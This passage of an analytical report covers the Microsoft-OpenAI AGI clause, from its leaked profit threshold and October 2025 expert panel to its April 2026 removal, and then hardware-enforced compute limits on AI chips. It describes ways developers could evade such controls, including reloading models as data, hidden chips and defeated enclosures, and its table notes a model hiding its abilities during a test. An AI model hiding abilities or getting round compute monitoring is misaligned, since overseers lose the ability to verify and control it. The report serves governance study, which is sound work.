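The evidence for a more measurable definition of AGI comes from leaked documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, which The Information reported on in December 2024. According to the summary that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published that agreement.

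Evidence from *Musk v. Altman* supports the scale of this figure. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. The memo is firmer evidence than a leak, but it concerns what Microsoft could earn and does not confirm that the companies defined AGI in the same way.

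If the leak is accurate, the threshold made commercial sense, because Microsoft would lose its access only once OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. But applying it would still have required judgment. An auditor can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, but whether its systems could earn that much is a matter of forecasting. The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it could have claimed the ability years before earning the money. The threshold may also have increased over time if it was tied to the investors' maximum, since four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion.

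Leaked accounts conflict on what a declaration of AGI would have done. The Information described it as the only risk to Microsoft's access; Microsoft would otherwise have had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. But The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Outsiders cannot resolve the conflict without seeing the later contracts.

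### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for the restructuring that its agreements with California and Delaware eventually allowed. Landymore reports in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* that OpenAI had failed to get that approval and was considering an antitrust suit. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, summarizing reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Nadella had dismissed a company's claim to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking." OpenAI could still use the threat of a declaration to bargain for Microsoft's approval.

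Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September (Microsoft, 2025) and a definitive agreement on October 28. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The table is based on the terms Microsoft (2025) published.

| Subject | Before verification | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has exclusive rights | Microsoft keeps rights through 2032, including to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails," but not exclusively |
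| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights until 2030 at the latest | Rights end |
| Access to OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that other software uses | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Exclusivity ends |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue | The revenue share ends |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP to build AGI itself | Limits on computing power, which apply until OpenAI declares AGI | No limit mentioned |

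For the exclusive rights, the announcement gives the end point only as "AGI," but presumably the companies meant verified AGI there too.

The stakes for Microsoft were now much lower. Under the original clause it could have lost OpenAI's best technology. Now it would lose exclusivity, access to research secrets and a share of revenue, but keep the models until 2032. This may explain why it accepted a panel that the public knew so little about. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticizes the companies for not disclosing the panel's members, its criteria or what AGI meant, and says that Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline. The companies later confirmed that the contract contained a definition, but they did not publish it.

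Altman's statements suggest how loose such a standard can be. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". When he and OpenAI's chief scientist later set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, they said they would "define what that means" at that point.

Adding experts reduces some kinds of error but not others. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right about 90% of the time. But if one counts occupations and another counts wages, they are answering different questions, and a vote shows only which reading is more popular. An expert panel needs an agreed test, access to the unreleased model, a deadline, a rule on whether its verdict is final, and a fair method of appointment, such as the one for Microsoft's antitrust committee.

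The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

### From AGI to calendar dates

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding from investors including Amazon. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and that OpenAI would buy computing capacity on Amazon's own chips. In a joint statement the same day, published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed.

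Both were gone 59 days later. According to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would breach its Azure contract. Microsoft considered suing but did not. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

OpenAI (2026) published the main terms of the amendment on April 27. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell on any cloud, though its products normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

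OpenAI's announcement does not mention the AGI clause. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both inferred from its wording about technology progress that the clause had ended. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, states directly that the companies scrapped it. According to the report, OpenAI also said it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products.

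The trigger therefore no longer governs the license, the exclusivity, the revenue share or, it seems, the research. Until OpenAI declared AGI, the contract also limited Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI. The April announcement does not mention these limits, so they could survive in the unpublished contract. No later amendment seems to have become public by early December 2026.

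By then the two companies' dependence on each other had changed since 2019, when OpenAI needed a rich backer. OpenAI now had a valuation of $852 billion, money from Amazon and the prospect of a stock market listing. Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion, but around 70% of its AI business still depended on OpenAI, according to an analysis of its filings reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). A sudden loss of rights would have hurt Microsoft more than in 2019, and exclusivity was now limiting OpenAI's growth. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times.

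OpenAI never invoked the clause, but it got favorable terms in exchange for giving it up. That is a sensible commercial result, but it shows a limit of self-executing terms, which protect each party if the other changes its mind but not if both agree to change the terms. The original clause was supposed to serve OpenAI's charitable mission as well as its business. A judge had to approve the authors' settlement with Anthropic, but Microsoft and OpenAI could rewrite this contract on their own, and OpenAI's duty to notify California of certain changes does not cover the commercial terms. The public may not have lost much, since the clause would have kept AGI from Microsoft without limiting what OpenAI itself did with it, but nobody had to make that argument to a judge or an attorney general before the companies removed the clause.

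### A date, a revenue figure and a judgment about capability

An example with invented figures shows why the companies preferred dates. Suppose OpenAI has revenue of $40 billion a year and pays Microsoft 20% of it, which is $8 billion a year, or about $22 million a day. The contract could end the payments on December 31, 2030, in the first year when audited revenue reaches $50 billion, or when OpenAI achieves AGI.

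| | Calendar date | Audited revenue | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observes it | Anyone | OpenAI and its auditor, and Microsoft if it can inspect the books | OpenAI, and experts if it gives them the model |
| Who can dispute it | Either company, but only over details such as which sales fall before the date | Either company, over what counts as revenue | Either company, over the definition, the tests and the experts |
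| Length of a dispute | About a week | About six months | Perhaps 18 months |
| Payments at stake meanwhile | $150 million | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| How to game it | Delay sales until after the date | Bring sales forward, or book them under another product | Time the declaration, train the model for the tests, pick sympathetic experts |

The durations are rough estimates. Contracts that depend on financial accounts commonly give each side a month or so to object, then send the disagreement to an independent accountant. The nearest precedent in AI for judging capability is METR's review of Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research, which took 113 days to appear even with the company's cooperation. Two companies fighting over billions of dollars would cooperate less, and the loser could go to court.

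The revenue trigger also has a weakness, because a small change in revenue can end the payments. If OpenAI were heading for $49 billion, it could offer discounts to bring $1 billion of January's sales into December and end payments of about $10 billion a year. A cap on total payments mostly avoids this, since each sale counts toward the cap whenever it happens. The April agreement combines such a cap with an end date, which leaves a smaller incentive to shift sales. Moving $1 billion of sales from December 2030 to January 2031 would save OpenAI $200 million if it had not yet reached the cap.

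A date is hard to manipulate because it does not depend on what OpenAI builds. If OpenAI achieves AGI in 2027, its payments to Microsoft will still continue. That suits two companies that want predictable income and costs, but it does not help anyone who wants a safeguard to begin when AI becomes dangerous. A panel can still serve that purpose if the contract limits the damage from delay. The disputed payments could go into escrow, as disputed bills do under the Google search judgment, so that neither side gains by stalling. A fixed date can also serve as a backstop. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel never reached a verdict.

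Another option is to replace the judgment about capability with a measurable quantity that tends to rise with capability. California's SB 53 counts the computing operations used in training, and the October agreement limited the computing power that Microsoft could use to build AGI. Counting operations is much easier than deciding what counts as "most economically valuable work". But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a more capable model below the threshold, and somebody still has to check how much computing power the developer used.

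## Commitments enforced by computing hardware

Some researchers want to build chips that enforce a limit on a developer's computing power by stopping when they reach it. This would be the most literal kind of self-executing term, because a developer could not exceed the agreed limit even if it decided to break its promise. Nobody has built a complete system. The most detailed proposal is a three-part study from April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It deals mainly with agreements between states, but two companies could use the same devices.

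### A guard on every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to each AI chip. A *guarantee processor* sits between the chip and the outside world and checks the data and instructions that pass through against an agreed set of rules. A *secure enclosure* protects the chip and the processor from tampering. The design is "flexible" because owners can install new rules later if the right parties have signed them.

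Each guarantee processor holds a secret key for signing statements, such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train." Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from a genuine device, without the developer having to reveal how it trained the model. Such signatures could have helped METR, whose most informative evidence Anthropic redacted, but only with claims precise enough for a computer to check.

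The kind of enclosure a chip needs depends on whether the developer's promise concerns the past or the future. To support a statement about past training, the enclosure only has to show an inspector whether anyone has opened it. That is not enough for a promise about the future, because an owner that no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure open and keep using the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore proposes that the enclosure destroy the chip before anyone can bypass the rules. For example, a wire mesh in the wall could detect drilling, and charged capacitors could then burn out the circuits.

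### A six-month promise

A *binding commitment*, in this proposal, is a set of rules that an owner installs on its own chips for a fixed period and cannot remove until the period ends. Suppose that developers A and B have 100,000 chips each. They agree that from January 1 to June 30 neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The agreement could work like this:

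1. Both developers examine the rule software, which is open source, and settle on one version.
2. Each installs it with an expiry date of June 30. A secure clock in the device tracks the date, and the device blocks any return to older software.
3. Every device signs a statement giving its software version and expiry date. B checks A's 100,000 signatures against a list of A's chips and inspects a random sample of enclosures. A does the same to B.
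4. During training, the guarantee processors count operations and block any step that would take a model past the limit.

Neither developer will want to lock its chips first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, each locking part of its stock at a time. If they alternate in batches of 10,000, neither is ever more than 10,000 locked chips ahead of the other.

Counting operations is hard because thousands of chips work on one model and pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and send the list along with the data. For a million chips, the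 list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, either developer could reach the limit in 29 days. Without the limit, it could do more than six times as much work by June 30, so keeping the promise means giving up a lot of computing.

A developer could try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the model elsewhere, and loading it back as if it were new training data. Petrie and Aarne would let outside data in only if an auditor had vouched for it or a dated record showed it was old enough, for example three months old. That delay is too short for A and B, because 29 days of training, 90 days of waiting and 29 more days of training would produce a model with twice the permitted operations by day 148. The delay would have to last as long as the promise, and an auditor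 would then have to examine any newer data.

The agreement is also vulnerable at the end of the period. If both developers wait until June 30 to decide about renewal, A could prepare in secret and start a huge training run on July 1. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties commit to renewing some time before the rules expire. If A and B agree to renew by April 30 and A does not, B finds out two months before either can exceed the limit. B can use those months to renegotiate or to prepare its own run. The chips do not enforce the commitment to renew, but each developer can see whether the other has kept it.

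### What the device can measure

A guarantee processor can check facts about a computation but has little information about what the computation is for.

| Claim | Can the device check it? |
|---|---|
| The model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if it can also account for outside data |
| The developer trained on these files | Yes, but an auditor has to say what is in them |
| This test ran on this model and gave this score | Yes |
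| The test covers the dangers that matter | No |
| The model did not hide its abilities during the test | Not reliably |
| The owner looked for software flaws to fix them, not to exploit them | No, because the computation can be the same |
| Several small models do not work together as one large one | Only in part |

Existing processors can already verify some aspects of a safety test. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how to run a confidential test inside a secure area of an ordinary processor, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list of fingerprints, and each party checks the list for itself. The signatures would be just as valid if the test were too easy, so experts still have to judge whether it was done well. The parties could argue about that as Microsoft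 and OpenAI could have argued about AGI.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking whether a developer followed a technical rule does not establish that the rule achieves its purpose. A fixed limit on computing operations also allows more capable models as training methods improve, though this matters less over six months than over six years.

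### Objections to locking the chips

The rules restrict only the locked chips, so a developer could keep all of them within the limit and still train a larger model on older or rented chips. In the final part of the ARIA study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that enforcement in only some data centers adds little for this reason. They propose a register of AI chips, with inspections of factories and data centers and help from intelligence agencies. Registering new chips would be feasible because so few companies make them.

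Existing chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified facilities housing only 15% of them. It concludes that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. A and B have an easier task because each has to account for only one rival's chips, though these include chips the rival rents.

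Security flaws could do more damage than hidden chips. Petrie and Aarne say that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware should make tampering evident, the standard nuclear inspectors use, rather than impossible. That standard would suit signed records of past chip use better than locks on future use. For example, if A finds a way round the rules in February, B's chips stay locked until June 30 even if B can prove what A has done.

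Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to weigh this problem. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *q* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

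With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *q* is below 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, *q* has to be below 0.56. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, the injured side can respond as soon as it detects a breach, which keeps *q* close to 0.5. If the lock fails on one side only, locked chips delay the other side's response and raise *q*. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, although their study proposes the locks. The values are guesses, and a start-up that expects to fail unless it wins might put *W* far above 2.

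Mistakes in the rules are another danger, because the lock that makes a commitment credible also makes mistakes hard to correct. Under *Rufo*, a judge can relax a decree that has become unworkable, but a locked chip has no equivalent of the judge. A bug that blocked ordinary customer work could cost A months of revenue. Aarne and Petrie would start with short periods, perhaps a month, until the software has proved reliable. The ARIA study also proposes fallback rules that always permit some safe or small-scale computing, but Aarne and Petrie warn that nobody could patch a flaw in the fallback rules without the users' cooperation.

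The devices can also accept changes signed by a set number of named parties. A and B could allow early release if both sign, but B would remain bound if A cheated and refused to sign. They could instead require signatures from any two of A, B and a neutral party. B could then be released with the neutral party's signature, but the promise would again depend on somebody's decision.

With more parties, the right to sign new rules gives each party power over the others. If every party has to approve new rules, the party most tolerant of risk can block stricter ones. If the old rules also expire on a fixed date, one party can threaten to let everybody's chips shut down unless it gets its way. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules, but some parties might then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for their own data centers. Devices that report which version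 of the rules they are running would expose some of this cheating, but not on chips whose owner claims to have lost them.

The weaker side may have little choice about accepting the rules. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, see the technology as helping weaker parties, since the alternative is often tight access restrictions that entrench unequal power. A country that could not otherwise buy advanced chips might get them by proving how it uses them. Petrie and colleagues add that devices set up only for verification give governments no new coercive power. But they recommend writing hardware security requirements into export controls, and a buyer that must accept the seller's terms or go without chips is not bargaining freely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote as a bloc, which is similar to Galanter's remedy of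 organizing one-shotters into groups. That would give them a say in the rules, though probably a small one.

### Checks without locked chips

Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts, describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate equipment, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

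Whistleblowing is more promising than it may sound, because a large secret training run needs many people. If, for illustration, each employee who knows about the run has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% when 200 know and 18% when 20 know. This assumes that employees decide independently, but loyalty or fear could easily make that false. AI agents may also reduce the number of people who need to know.

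Power meters are attractive because an outsider can install them without trusting the developer's chips. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, because the energy an operation uses depends on how the chip carries it out, which the developer controls. The limit became much tighter when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions. A and B would then have to give a trusted third party their code and data, which many developers would resist.

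### How ready the parts are

| Component | State of development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Need little preparation, effectiveness uncertain | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring | Usable now | Ansari, April 2026 |
| Signed records from existing processors | Available, but weak against an owner who can tamper with the hardware | *Double Blind Evals*, November 2026, and Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
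| Enclosure that reveals tampering | Two to ten person-years to adapt existing methods | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
| Enclosure that destroys the chip | The tamper-responsive enclosures on sale protect small security processors, not hot AI chips | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
| Open design for a guarantee processor | 10 to 40 person-years | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
| Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip | No working prototype | Ansari, April 2026 |
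| Trusted software for monitoring chips from inside | Does not exist yet | Kimpson and colleagues, November 2026 |

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large data centers by 2027, which now looks out of reach. They estimated that new chips with built-in devices would displace older chips in leading AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started on the devices. If a manufacturer started today, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding devices to existing chips could be faster, taking two to four years if the integration went smoothly. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, because the plan depends on a handful of companies making all the advanced chips.

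Two developers that wanted a six-month limit on training runs in January 2027 would have to do without hardware locks. They could exchange signed records of their runs, have an outside firm compare these with power use and cloud bills, and promise to protect employees who report a breach. Each would have a fair chance of catching the other in a breach, but the chips would not prevent a run from exceeding 10²⁶ operations.
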